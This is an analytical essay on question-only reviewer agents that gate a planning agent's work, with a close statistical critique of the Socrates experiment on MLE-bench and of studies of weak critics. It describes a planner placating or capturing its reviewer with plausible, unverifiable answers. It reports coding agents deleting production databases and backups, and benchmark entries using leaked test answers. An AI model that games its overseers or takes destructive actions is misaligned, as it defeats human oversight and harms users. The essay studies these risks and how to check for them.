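# Question-only agents as a check on planning agents

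## The arrangement and the two questions it raises

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can run code, edit files and query databases, and it can carry a task through many steps with little human help. Because it acts on its own plans, people who deploy one often use a second agent to check it. Some checkers read the code and report its bugs, and others rewrite the plan. A question-only agent is among the least powerful checkers, because it can do little more than ask the first agent about its plan.

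The arrangement has a planner and a questioner. The planner makes the plan, holds the tools and does the work. The questioner checks the planner by asking questions, and may not supply answers, give orders or use tools. It also doesn't see the artifact, which is the work itself (code, data, logs, documents), only what the planner says about it. The questions have force because of an approval gate, a rule that the planner may not go on until the questioner has approved the plan.

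Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. The planner proposes to copy the tables across, point the application at the copy and delete the original. It says last night's backup will cover any mishap. The questioner asks, "How do you know you could restore the backup?"

Someone who knows little about databases could ask this good question, and asking it could have helped GitLab, a company that hosts code for software teams, before its outage in January 2017. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer who meant to wipe a standby server wiped the main one instead, and about 300 gigabytes were gone by the time the engineer stopped the command a second or two later. Colleagues then found that the storage bucket for the daily backups was empty. The backup program was too old for the database, so it quit with an error every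 time, and the mail server rejected the warning emails. The company nominally had several ways to recover, but it had to use a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

An engineer who answered the questioner the day before by describing the daily backup would have been sincere but wrong. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends that operators also check that their backups contain consistent, usable data, and test a restoration with the entire application running on the restored data.

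This arrangement raises the questions of whether such a questioner improves the plans of an agent more capable than itself, and what keeps the planner from winning approval with words alone. The two are linked because the approval gate that keeps the planner from ignoring the questioner also rewards it for doing whatever satisfies the questioner, and improving the plan is only one way to do that.

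### Four restrictions

A designer who limits a reviewer makes four separate choices, about what it may say, see and do, and how capable it is. Each can be limited without limiting the others. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), for instance, describes a critic (an agent that sees a piece of work and states what is wrong with it) that operates in a copy of the planner's environment. It is told to read as much as it likes, change nothing, and then write out the faults along with a corrected next step. The critic is therefore strictly limited in what it may do, but hardly at all in what it may see or say.

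The ban on statements is meant to stop the questioner's mistakes from spreading. Vrabac, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Socrates*, a test of a question-only adviser for a machine-learning agent, that a manager who issues directives passes its own blind spots on to the worker. A questioner has fewer ways to do this. If it wrongly believes that nightly backups are always reliable, it may fail to ask about them, but it cannot tell the planner to rely on them. But a questioner that knows the answer must also withhold it, and the planner may never find it. Questions can still convey information, however. "Does the version of your backup program match the version of your database?" would have led a GitLab engineer straight to the fault. The ban restricts only the form of what the questioner says, so how much information gets through depends on what the questioner knows and how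 pointed its questions are.

Hiding the artifact from the questioner guards against anchoring, the tendency of a starting point to influence later judgment. A reviewer who opens forty files of migration code will probably start to wonder whether the code is correct, and may never ask why the company has to delete the old tables on the same day. A questioner that sees only a short written plan has fewer details to distract it.

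But this restriction probably weakens the check more than the other three, and auditors have long had a rule about it. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, ranks evidence an auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Its procedures include inquiry (asking knowledgeable people), inspection (looking at the records), recalculation, and reperformance (carrying out a procedure afresh). According to the standard, asking the company's own staff does not by itself give sufficient evidence that a control works. For the backup, inspection would mean looking in the storage bucket, and reperformance would mean restoring the data. A questioner can do neither. The rule is a professional norm, and the standard cites no experiment to support it, but its logic also applies when staff are sincerely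 mistaken, as GitLab's were about their backups.

The questioner is denied tools so that it cannot cause damage itself. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that a coding agent helping an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, with an update had erased a live website and years of course data, because a setup mistake on a new laptop had made it unclear what was real and what was safe to delete. A reviewer with the same tools would be a second agent capable of such damage. Denying the questioner tools removes that risk, although the planner can still cause the same damage. Without tools, the questioner also cannot check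 anything for itself or step in once the work has begun. It can still withhold approval, and doing so for no good reason can halt useful work.

Finally, the questioner may be less capable than the planner. A company may choose this because a small model is cheap enough to question every plan, not just the alarming ones. In other settings the gap is unavoidable, as when the only available checker is a person who knows less than the planner. A weaker questioner may not think of the question that matters, and it may not be able to tell a good answer from a merely fluent one. The second failure seems more serious, because the questioner can work from a stock list of questions but has no such aid for judging the replies.

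### How a question can help without adding information

If the questioner supplies no facts, any improvement in the plan has to come from somewhere else. There are three candidates.

The question may prompt the planner to use knowledge it already has. The planner may know that a backup program has to match its database, in that it would say so if asked, yet draft the whole migration without considering it. Vrabac and colleagues call this a problem of activation and distinguish it from a lack of capacity.

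The question may instead prompt a test. For example, the planner tries to restore last night's backup on a spare machine and finds that there is nothing to restore. The plan then gains new information, but it comes from the backup itself, and neither agent had it before.

The question may help only because it prompts the planner to reread its draft, and the planner then notices a mistake. If so, any interruption would have worked as well, including "are you sure?" or "please carry on".

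It matters which of these produces the benefit. If it comes entirely from a second look, a one-line reminder to the planner to check its work would be a simpler way to get it. If it comes from unused knowledge, it is limited to what the planner already knows, and it may shrink as planners get better at using that knowledge. If it comes from tests, the planner needs tools and something to try them on, and the same questions would achieve much less in a discussion of, say, a five-year strategy.

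A transcript cannot settle the matter. It may show that the planner ran a trial restore straight after the question. It cannot show that the planner would have skipped the trial if the questioner had kept quiet, or had said something vague and friendly. For that, an experimenter needs planners who face the same task under different conditions. Let A be the average score of planners that work alone, Q the score of planners with a questioner, and E the score under an encouragement control, in which the second agent only says "keep going". Then

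Q − A = (E − A) + (Q − E).

Q − A is the whole gain from having a questioner. E − A is the part that any companion would produce, and Q − E is what the questions themselves add. An experimenter who measures only Q and A could credit the questions with a benefit that came from the pause. The encouragement also has to take up about as many turns and as much text as the questioning, or Q − E will include the value of extra time to think.

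Q − E still combines the effects of unused knowledge and testing. To separate them, the experimenter could add a group whose planners answer the same questions with their tools switched off until the discussion ends. If those planners do as well as the ones with tools, tests during the discussion did not cause the gain. This separates the two effects only roughly, because a planner that remembers an important check while its tools are off can run it later.

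### Placation, capture and the honest answer

In the backup example, the planner might reply that backups run every night, that the company encrypts them and keeps a copy in a second region, and that the process follows industry practice. The questioner then approves. The reply may be entirely true even though nobody has tried to restore from a backup. This is placation, in which the planner gives answers that satisfy the questioner but leave the plan's faults in place. It does not require an intention to deceive. A planner that has learned to produce replies people find satisfactory will placate routinely, and may have no more evidence than the questioner that the bucket is empty.

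A questioner is captured when it comes to judge as the planner wishes, so that its approval no longer depends on the plan's quality. Suppose it has reviewed forty migrations by the same planner, and each time the planner has remarked that trial restores take an hour and never find a problem. By the forty-first, the questioner has stopped asking about trial restores and accepts the words "standard backup procedure" as enough. Capture differs from placation, in which a single answer can satisfy a questioner whose standards are still sound. One could test for capture by submitting a good plan and a faulty one in the same style and checking whether the verdicts differ.

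The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulators, where the usual definition is stricter. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) counts regulation as captured only if the industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns it from the public interest towards the industry's. For a questioner, the planner's intent doesn't matter, because the questioner's approval is worth equally little whether or not the planner schemed for it. Cultural capture, which doesn't require bribery, is a closer fit. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) defines it as social and psychological processes that bring regulators' beliefs and behaviour into line with those of the firms they regulate and push other viewpoints aside.

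Two of Carpenter and Moss's points do apply to question-only agents. Capture comes in degrees, and a weakly captured regulator still does more good than no regulator. Similarly, a questioner that has become lenient about backups may still catch other faults. They also complain that observers are far too quick to diagnose capture just because an industry benefited from a rule. A questioner that approves nearly everything may likewise simply have a planner that writes good plans.

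Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to regardless of the evidence, is an obvious way for one language model to capture another. A sycophantic questioner can accept the planner's assurances, while a sycophantic planner can interpret a neutral question as disapproval and drop a plan that was fine.

Not every change of mind is sycophancy, however. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes genuine agreement from its definition and allows that a shift in response to new evidence may be proper updating. *BASIL* (2025) warns that counting how often a model switches its answer will also capture rational updates. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model errs when it gives an assertion more weight than the evidence available at the time warrants, whether or not the assertion later proves true.

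That standard identifies the honest answers that should end the questioning. Suppose the planner includes a log and replies that it restored last night's backup on a spare server this morning, that the row counts matched, and that the application ran. The questioner should approve, and its approval is still sound if a disk failure ruins the backup that afternoon. An approval based on the reply about encryption and industry practice would be unsound even if the backup happened to work.

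The questioner cannot see the artifact, so it receives the log only as more text from the planner. A planner that never ran the restore could write the same reply word for word, so the questioner may be unable to tell an honest answer from a placating one, however carefully it reads. Telling them apart requires further questions whose answers are hard to invent consistently, or some arrangement outside the conversation.

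### Reading the evidence by its restrictions

Researchers have hardly tested the exact arrangement, with all four restrictions and an approval gate. The experiment by Vrabac and colleagues comes closest, but both of its agents ran on the same model, so there was no gap in capability between them. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a critic could only question the hypotheses of an agent in an optics laboratory, and a human scientist could veto or correct the plans. In *Socratic Students* (2025), a weaker model questions a stronger one, but the weaker model asks in order to improve its own answers.

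Most of the other evidence comes from less similar settings, such as devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against a plan, whatever they believe. Each case is relevant to the arrangement only through the restrictions they share. If a weak critic finds bugs in a strong model's code, that is some evidence that a critic can be useful despite being less capable than the model it checks, but very little evidence that it would have found the bugs without reading the code.

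## A question-only adviser for a machine-learning agent

The planner in *Socrates* is a machine-learning agent that enters data-science competitions. It writes code, trains models and reads the resulting scores, using a command line, Python and a folder of files. The questioner may not give it answers, which include stating facts, proposing solutions and recommending techniques. It also may not give orders or use tools. Slides by Vrabac and colleagues list "Use 5-fold CV" (a standard way of testing a model on several splits of the data) as a forbidden answer and "try a different architecture" as a forbidden order.

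Before each experiment, the planner writes a report stating its hypothesis, method and expected result. The questioner reads the report and replies either with questions or with a marker that means "approved". The planner may not run the experiment until it receives the marker. It can still use its tools during the discussion, so if the questioner asks how many of its input variables are useless, it can count them.

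The discussion runs for at most K rounds, and the strength of the gate depends on what happens when they run out. If the planner may then go ahead, or if the questioner has to approve in the last round, a planner can get a bad plan through by prolonging the discussion until the limit. The gate can stop a bad plan only if the planner then has to drop the experiment and write a new report.

A run consists of several sessions. When one ends, the planner loses its conversation, and a fresh copy starts the next session with only the experiment folders, the logs and a file holding the best score so far. The questioner remembers every discussion, so it can use a question to warn the new planner about what an earlier copy tried. Vrabac and colleagues chose this arrangement because an agent that works for hours in one conversation tends to get stuck making small refinements to a stalled approach.

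### Five competitions and three conditions

The competitions come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 75 past contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictive model. An agent receives the description and the data and submits predictions for a test set whose answers it cannot see. The grader compares the agent's score with those of the human contestants and awards a medal if that score would have won one in the original contest. Bronze goes to the top 10% in contests with a thousand or more teams and to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250.

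Vrabac and colleagues picked five of the 75, from different fields so that the result would not depend on one type of problem. In Statoil, the agent classifies objects in a small set of radar images as ships or icebergs. In COVID, it predicts how quickly RNA molecules of the kind used in vaccines degrade. In Ventilator, it predicts the air pressure inside a mechanical ventilator from moment to moment. In NFL, it uses tracking data and video to identify which American football players are in contact. In Smartphone, it estimates a phone's position from its satellite signals.

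Every agent ran on Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and every run had six hours, enough for 5 to 16 experiments. In the first condition, the planner worked alone. In the second, the encouragement control, it received remarks like "please continue to iterate and improve" that matched the questioner's in number of turns and amount of text. In the third, the planner faced the questioner under the full protocol. Discussions counted toward the six hours, so questions left less time for experiments.

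The table gives the scores on the hidden test data. Lower is better everywhere except NFL, which is scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where perfect predictions get 1 and guesses get around 0. Vrabac and colleagues report the gains from questions, and the gains from encouragement are calculated from their scores.

| Competition (measure) | Lone planner | Encouragement | Questions | Encouragement over lone planner | Questions over lone planner | Questions over encouragement |
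|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statoil (log loss) | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.229 | +1.6% | +10.5% | +8.9% |
| COVID (root mean squared error, averaged over columns) | 0.389 | 0.308 | 0.294 | +20.8% | +24.4% | +4.7% |
| Ventilator (mean absolute error) | 1.534 | 0.815 | 0.853 | +46.9% | +44.4% | −4.5% |
| NFL (Matthews correlation) | 0.198 | 0.537 | 0.584 | +171.2% | +195.4% | +8.8% |
| Smartphone (distance error) | 6.285 | 5.993 | 5.984 | +4.6% | +4.8% | +0.2% |
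| Mean | | | | +49.0% | +55.9% | +3.6% |

On Ventilator, at least, the planners were weak even with help. Vrabac and colleagues mention that an error of 0.008 would be 14 times below the gold-medal threshold, so the threshold is about 0.11. All three planners had errors at least seven times that large, which left plenty of room for almost any intervention to help.

### Two exchanges and a loss

After its first experiment on COVID, the planner reported a gap of 80.5% between its results on the training data and on the validation data, which it had held back to check the model. It proposed switching to XGBoost, a popular program for building models out of decision trees. The questioner asked, "is this overfitting, distribution shift, or something else?" A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Distribution shift means the two sets contain different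 kinds of examples. These problems have different remedies, and the planner had proposed one before finding out which problem it had.

So the planner measured how much the model relied on each of its 963 input features, and 512 of them had zero importance. The gap fell to 27.6%. Three later questions revealed that information had leaked into the choice of features, that two types of model disagreed by 21% about which features mattered (the planner had assumed they would agree), and that a change in how the planner scaled the target had made its eighth experiment impossible to compare with the others. The lone planner caught none of these problems. It got its best validation score on the first attempt and then spent ten experiments on variants of one family of models.

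This is a good example of a question prompting a test. Anyone who has taken an introductory course could have asked it, and the planner found the answer in the data. But it is hard to say how much the discovery helped. A trained model generally doesn't use features with zero importance, so deleting them should change little. The planner also dropped some 200 features that the model had been using, leaving about 250, and rescaled its data. The planner that heard only encouragement achieved most of the improvement without being asked about overfitting. It scored 0.308 on the hidden test, compared with 0.294 for the questioned planner and 0.389 for the one working alone.

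The second exchange, on NFL, took a single question. In this task, a model gives each pair of players a probability of being in contact, and a threshold turns the probabilities into yes or no. The planner working alone tuned its threshold on the same validation data it used to score itself. It scored 0.557 on that data and 0.198 on the hidden test. In the other run, the questioner asked, "who chose the threshold 0.3, and how?" The planner then began setting its threshold using only the training data, and it scored 0.639 in validation and 0.584 on the test. Vrabac and colleagues write that the questioner "enforced" the change. Since the questioner could not give orders, it presumably did so by withholding approval.

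Their diagnosis is less convincing than the question. Choosing a threshold on validation data is ordinary practice, provided one then judges the result on other data. Choosing it on the training data is a problem because models tend to be overconfident about examples they have already seen. Tuning one number seldom lowers a model's score by nearly two-thirds, so the lone planner may have had some other, unidentified fault. The questioned planner also differed in other ways. It used 18 features, up from 10 at the start, along with a different family of models and ensembles of several trained copies. A planner given only encouragement scored 0.537 without anyone mentioning a threshold.

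On Ventilator, the encouraged planner did better than the questioned one, with an error of 0.815 against 0.853. The lone planner had built a feature from the pressure at the previous moment, although pressure was what it was supposed to predict. The feature was available in training but contained only zeros at test time. The planner did not flag its implausibly low validation error of 0.008, and its error on the hidden test was 1.534. The slides for *Socrates* credit the questioner with catching this kind of leak on Ventilator, whereas the project website claims only that its standard questions are designed to catch it.

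Vrabac and colleagues argue that the planner lost on Ventilator because the task rewards trying many combinations of features quickly, and the questioned planner spent its turns on discussion while the encouraged one built more models. This could well be true, since discussion takes time under a fixed budget. But they ran each condition only once, so the 4.5% difference could be due to chance, as could the 4.7% win on COVID.

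For someone who wants a check on a planner, the validation scores may be more interesting than the test scores. On Statoil, the lone planner had a validation loss of 0.167 but a test loss of 0.255, so anyone relying on the validation figure would have been badly misled. The questioned planner had a worse validation loss, 0.236, but its test loss was 0.229. On NFL, the questioned planner's score fell by about 9% between validation and test, while the lone planner's fell by 64.5%. According to Vrabac and colleagues, the encouraged planner's figures were in between. If this pattern held over many runs, it would mean that questioning makes a planner's estimates of its own performance more reliable, which would be valuable even if the performance didn't improve.

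### The 55.9% headline

The average gain of 55.9% over the lone planner is calculated correctly, but 39 of those points come from NFL. Without NFL, the average gain is 21%.

The scale is part of the problem. A planner that reduces its error can never gain more than 100%, because error cannot fall below zero. A correlation that starts near zero can gain much more than that, and the lone planner started at only 0.198. If the NFL scores are instead measured by how far they fall short of a perfect 1, the shortfall drops from 0.802 to 0.416, a gain of 48%, and the average gain over the five competitions becomes about 26%.

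The larger problem is that encouragement gains nearly as much. Split into E − A and Q − E, as in the previous section, expressed as percentages of the lone planner's score and averaged, the whole gain is

55.9 = 49.0 + 6.9.

About seven-eighths of the headline gain also appeared when the second agent only encouraged the planner and said nothing about the plan. The encouraged planner's score is the fairer baseline for judging the questions, and their average advantage over it is 3.6%. With the NFL scale changed, encouragement still accounts for 23 of the 26 points. Vrabac and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the gain comes from "the nature of questioning rather than extra interaction", but their own control suggests that most of it comes from the extra interaction.

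However, almost nine-tenths of the 49% average gain from encouragement came from two competitions, NFL and Ventilator, where the lone planner did disastrously. Another lone run might have avoided both failures, so 49% isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of encouragement. There is some evidence that persistence matters. Chan and colleagues found that two general-purpose agent programs often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. A third program, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its score. All three used GPT-4o, and AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% for the other two. But AIDE was also built specifically for Kaggle, so the prompting can't explain the whole difference.

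Luck could explain some of the improvement. Vrabac and colleagues describe their results as "single-seed gains", meaning one run for each competition and condition. OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, the benchmark's public repository, recommends at least three runs because agents' results vary so much. The only repeated runs in *Socrates* are ten by the lone planner on Smartphone, where lower scores are better. They averaged 4.07 with a standard deviation of 0.63. Vrabac and colleagues write that the questioned planner's 3.47 was more than one standard deviation better than this average, but it was slightly less, since that would require a score below 4.07 − 0.63 = 3.44. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in six of the lone planner's runs would do at least as well as 3.47.

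These figures also don't match the table, where the questioned planner scored 5.984 on Smartphone and the planner working alone scored 6.285. Most likely, the ten runs have validation scores and the table has test scores. If so, the comparison doesn't measure performance on the hidden test. Smartphone was also an unfortunate choice because OpenAI lists it among the benchmark's faulty competitions, since some of the files that agents receive contain information that makes a perfect score trivial. The agents in *Socrates* evidently did not exploit this information, as their errors were around six.

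Still, the ten runs give a rough idea of the noise. Their standard deviation was 15.5% of the mean. If the other competitions are similar, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 22%, more than twice the largest advantage of questions over encouragement, which was 8.9%. Winning four competitions out of five is also weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least four heads in five tosses almost 19% of the time, and one of the four wins was by 0.2%.

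A standard formula gives the number of runs per condition needed to detect a difference δ between two groups with standard deviation σ, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)².

With σ at 15.5% and δ at 3.6%, n is about 290, or nearly 60 runs on each of the five competitions. Detecting even a true advantage of 9% on a single competition would take almost 50 runs in each condition. The experiment therefore does not show whether the questions help a good deal or add nothing beyond encouragement.

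### What else differed between the conditions

Even if a larger experiment confirmed the advantage over encouragement, it wouldn't show that the questions caused it. The full protocol also differs from the encouragement control in its uneven memory and approval gate, which Vrabac and colleagues list as parts of the questioning condition only.

Restarting an agent with a clear memory can help even if nobody asks it questions. In *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent handed over its work after at most five experiments, and the next started with the shared files and an empty conversation. When the next agent was another copy of the same model, the medal rate on the full benchmark rose from 72.4% to 76.0% for Claude Opus 5, from 68.0% to 72.0% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 54.2% to 56.0% for Kimi K3. The researchers ran these restarts only once each, and the restarted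 agents also ended with a review of all their candidate solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarting. But they also found a reason why restarts might work, which is that in long single sessions the models' average response was 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours.

How an agent stores its past work also matters. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten MLE-bench competitions. The baseline dropped the oldest attempts, while the modified version gave agents a separate short summary of every earlier attempt and let them reopen any attempt in full. This one change improved scores by 1.6% to 7.9%, depending on the model. The scale differs from the one in *Socrates*, but gains of this size can be as large as the 3.6% at issue.

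The gate could also have an effect of its own. A planner that cannot proceed has to go over its plan again, and might improve it even if the questions are poor. Giving the encourager the same memory and the same power to withhold approval would leave the questions as the only difference. The encouraged planner probably wrote reports too, because Vrabac and colleagues matched the turns of the two advisers. E − A would then already include any benefit from putting a plan into words.

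The reports also limited what the questioner could catch. It never saw the code, so it could have spotted the leaky pressure feature only if the planner had listed it, or if the planner had reported its error of 0.008 and the questioner had known enough to find that suspicious. No one compared approved plans with rejected ones, so it is largely unclear how often a merely plausible answer was enough for approval.

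Vrabac and colleagues' own examples contradict their explanation, which is that the questioner cannot transfer information and so any improvement must come from what the planner already knows. In one example, the questioner mentions that an earlier attempt with pretrained models transferred poorly to this data, then asks what makes the new approach different. The fresh planner may not have known about that result. They acknowledge that the question contains this fact, but allow it because it supplies no analysis. "How many features have zero importance?" reveals less, but it still points the planner to a specific check. If the planner runs that check, the answer comes from the data, not from the planner's memory.

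This means the results cannot show that unused knowledge was the bottleneck, though the questions are no less useful. The results are equally consistent with an adviser that helps by remembering what went wrong last time and pointing to the right test.

Both agents were Claude Haiku, so evidence about a questioner less capable than its planner has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of critics weaker than the model they correct. Vrabac and colleagues argue against debate between AI agents on the grounds that agents built on the same model converge on the same errors. Using one model for both agents weakens that argument, because a Haiku questioner has the same gaps as a Haiku planner. If the model has never learned about some kind of data leak, neither agent will ask about it.

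### MLE-bench since 2024

Leading models answer more than 88% of exam questions about machine-learning methods correctly, but Vrabac and colleagues write that the best agents win medals in only 16.9% of MLE-bench competitions. They conclude that models contain far more knowledge than they apply, and this gap motivates their work.

The 16.9% dates from October 2024, when Chan and colleagues published the benchmark, and was achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE. The figure was therefore old by 2026, and it came from a different model than the one in *Socrates*. Chan and colleagues also found reasons for low scores other than unused knowledge. Agents overloaded the machine's memory or disk, planned without regard to the time limit, and often failed to submit a valid entry (even o1-preview submitted one in only 82.8% of attempts). With eight attempts at each competition instead of one,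 o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1%, which again shows how much a single run depends on luck. Medals are also hard to win, and a person who knew the textbook by heart could still finish outside the top tenth of a thousand teams.

By February 2026 the best entry on OpenAI's leaderboard had reached 77.8%, though its makers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. The best entry not flagged for this stood at 61.3%. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours, from one run each. The paper describes 76.0% as the highest rate reported on the full benchmark, but a month earlier Li and colleagues had reported 78.2% in six hours by having Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol take turns on the same files. Claude Opus 5 alone, with no adviser, got 72.4% in the same time.

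Unlike the questioner, the supervisor in Pro² Agent may give orders, suggest solutions and look at the work as it happens. It keeps a list of the problems that seem to be holding the solution back, along with possible remedies and its confidence in each. It sets goals and time limits for the agent that writes the code, and inspects that agent's work every ten steps. A separate reviewer reads the code before a full experiment can start and may reject it, with reasons. Validation results are graded outside the coding agent's workspace, using answers it cannot reach, so that it cannot grade itself.

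So one of the strongest systems on the benchmark lifts nearly every restriction that *Socrates* imposes. The difference in ability is also reversed, since the supervisor runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the coding agent and reviewer run on the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues didn't test a question-only adviser, so their results don't show that one would do worse. Their tests of individual parts concern the list of problems. On the 22 easiest competitions, the medal rate was 89.4% with the full list and 56.1% when the system tracked only its code and scores. Those tests don't establish how much the supervisor's inspections or the reviewer's power to reject code contributed.

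Vrabac and colleagues leave open whether stronger planners would benefit from questions, but expect the benefit to shrink without vanishing. Results with other kinds of scaffolding suggest that questions could even make stronger planners perform worse. Li and colleagues tried three specialised programs for managing a machine-learning agent on 16 MLE-bench competitions. With an older DeepSeek model, the best of the three raised the medal rate from 16.7% to 25.0%. A newer DeepSeek model won medals in 77.1% of the competitions using only its maker's standard software. All three programs lowered that rate, by between 8 and 40 percentage points, although they had two to four times as long to work. None of the three was a question-only adviser, but a question about overfitting is less likely to help a planner that would have checked for it anyway, and the discussion still takes time.

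## Weak critics of stronger models

Unlike *Socrates*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested a checker less capable than the model it checks, though theirs is a critic that reads the work. A strong model answers a problem. A weak model reads the problem and the answer and writes a critique. The strong model then reads the problem, its own answer and the critique, and answers again. If x is the problem, S the strong model and W the weak one, the loop is

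a = S(x), c = W(x, a), r = S(x, a, c),

and only the revised answer, r, counts towards the score. Jin and colleagues argue that the critic doesn't need to know the solution. It can help by pointing out that the answer ignores a condition, or that a boundary case needs checking, as long as it doesn't mislead.

In one reported test, the weak model (Qwen3-1.7B) alone solved 40% of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the strong model (Qwen3-8B) alone solved 71.67%. With the weak model's critiques, the strong model solved 75.00%, or 45 problems instead of 43, a difference that chance could easily produce. Still, the critiques did not lower the strong model's score, even though the weak model failed 60% of the problems on its own.

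The other tests paired Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, with a critic from the same family about a quarter of its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions. The gain was much larger on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit or a required phrase. Accuracy there rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

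### Good and bad critiques over sixteen attempts

Jin and colleagues also gave the strong model up to 16 independent attempts at each problem. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the first k final answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, even if the model could not have identified which one.

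Pass@16 is a generous measure for a planner, which carries out only one plan. Sixteen random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.99), so a critique that only makes the model's answers more varied could raise pass@16 on GPQA without making any single answer more reliable.

To test whether critique quality matters, the researchers picked one critique per problem and attached it to all 16 first answers. They took the "best" critique from an attempt in which a wrong answer became right after the critique, and the "worst" from one in which a right answer became wrong. In a third condition, they picked the critique at random.

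| Critique | GPQA Diamond, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, about 10 of the 13 points gained remained even with the worst critiques. The content of the critique seems to have mattered little, perhaps because a model can reread its instructions and see that it went over the word limit. On GPQA, the worst critiques erased the whole gain. A science question doesn't list requirements that the model can check its answer against, and a model that follows a bad hint may end up with a different wrong answer.

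The "worst" critiques are probably milder than the name suggests, because for many problems no critique turned a right answer into a wrong one. With a single attempt there is only one critique, so the "best" and "worst" scores should match, but on IFEval they were 73.8% and 68.3%. Either chance caused this gap or the researchers picked from more attempts than they describe, so small differences between these conditions deserve little weight.

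A more serious problem is that no condition has the strong model revise its answer without a critique, which would serve the same purpose as the encouragement control in *Socrates*. In the "none" condition, the model answers only once, so 16 attempts with critiques involve 32 answers from the strong model, compared with 16 without. It is fairer to compare eight attempts with critiques to 16 without. The advantage of critiques on GPQA then shrinks to 2.5 points (86.4% against 83.8%), and on AIME the attempts without critiques solve one more problem. On IFEval, critiques keep a lead of about ten points, but that is also where their content made the least difference.

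### Revising without a critic

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did include such a control in *The Cost of Consensus*, though they were studying discussion among equals. In each team, ten copies of one small model answered a problem, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the discussion condition, each copy saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising. In the self-correction condition, it got the same kind of revision prompt with only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, which gave it extra text but no information about its own problem.

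| Test | Model | One copy, one answer | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM-Hard) | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard exam questions (from MMLU) | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
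| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Self-correction beat discussion in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Reasoning about an unrelated problem helped Qwen with arithmetic more than reasoning about the actual problem did. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning was coherent and may have demonstrated some useful arithmetic.

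The first column comes from a single copy and the others from a vote of ten, so the gap between them mixes the effects of voting and revising. For Qwen on arithmetic, the two can be partly separated. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote at that stage could have scored higher. After two rounds of self-correction, the team scored 61.0%, so revision added at least 21 points without outside input. Part of this gain may reflect extra room to work, because the first prompt limited the copies to four lines and the revision prompt did not repeat that limit.

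The worst result in the table, Ministral's 20.7%, is less reliable than the rest. The researchers capped each arithmetic reply at 350 tokens. On the exam questions, the same cap cut off Ministral's replies before they gave an answer, and the researchers raised it there but not for arithmetic. The discussion may have harmed Ministral mainly by making its replies too long for the cap.

These copies were equals that shared their answers with one another, not weak critics, and they often adopted whichever answer was most popular. The study also used models far behind current ones. But it does show that reconsidering an answer can produce a large gain by itself, and in Jin and colleagues' design any such gain would be counted as the critic's effect.

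Other experiments suggest that asking a model to revise its answer isn't always enough. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a model corrected grammatical errors in Chinese text and then revised its corrections. With full critiques from a critic trained for the task, its score rose from 19.0 to 46.4 on a scale that weights precision (how many of its changes were right) more heavily than recall (how many of the errors it fixed). When the critic could only mark the answer as correct or reply "Incorrect; please try again", recall rose slightly and precision fell sharply. This feedback didn't show where the mistakes were, so the model presumably changed text that had been fine. Critiques from an untrained critic left the score lower than it was with no critique.

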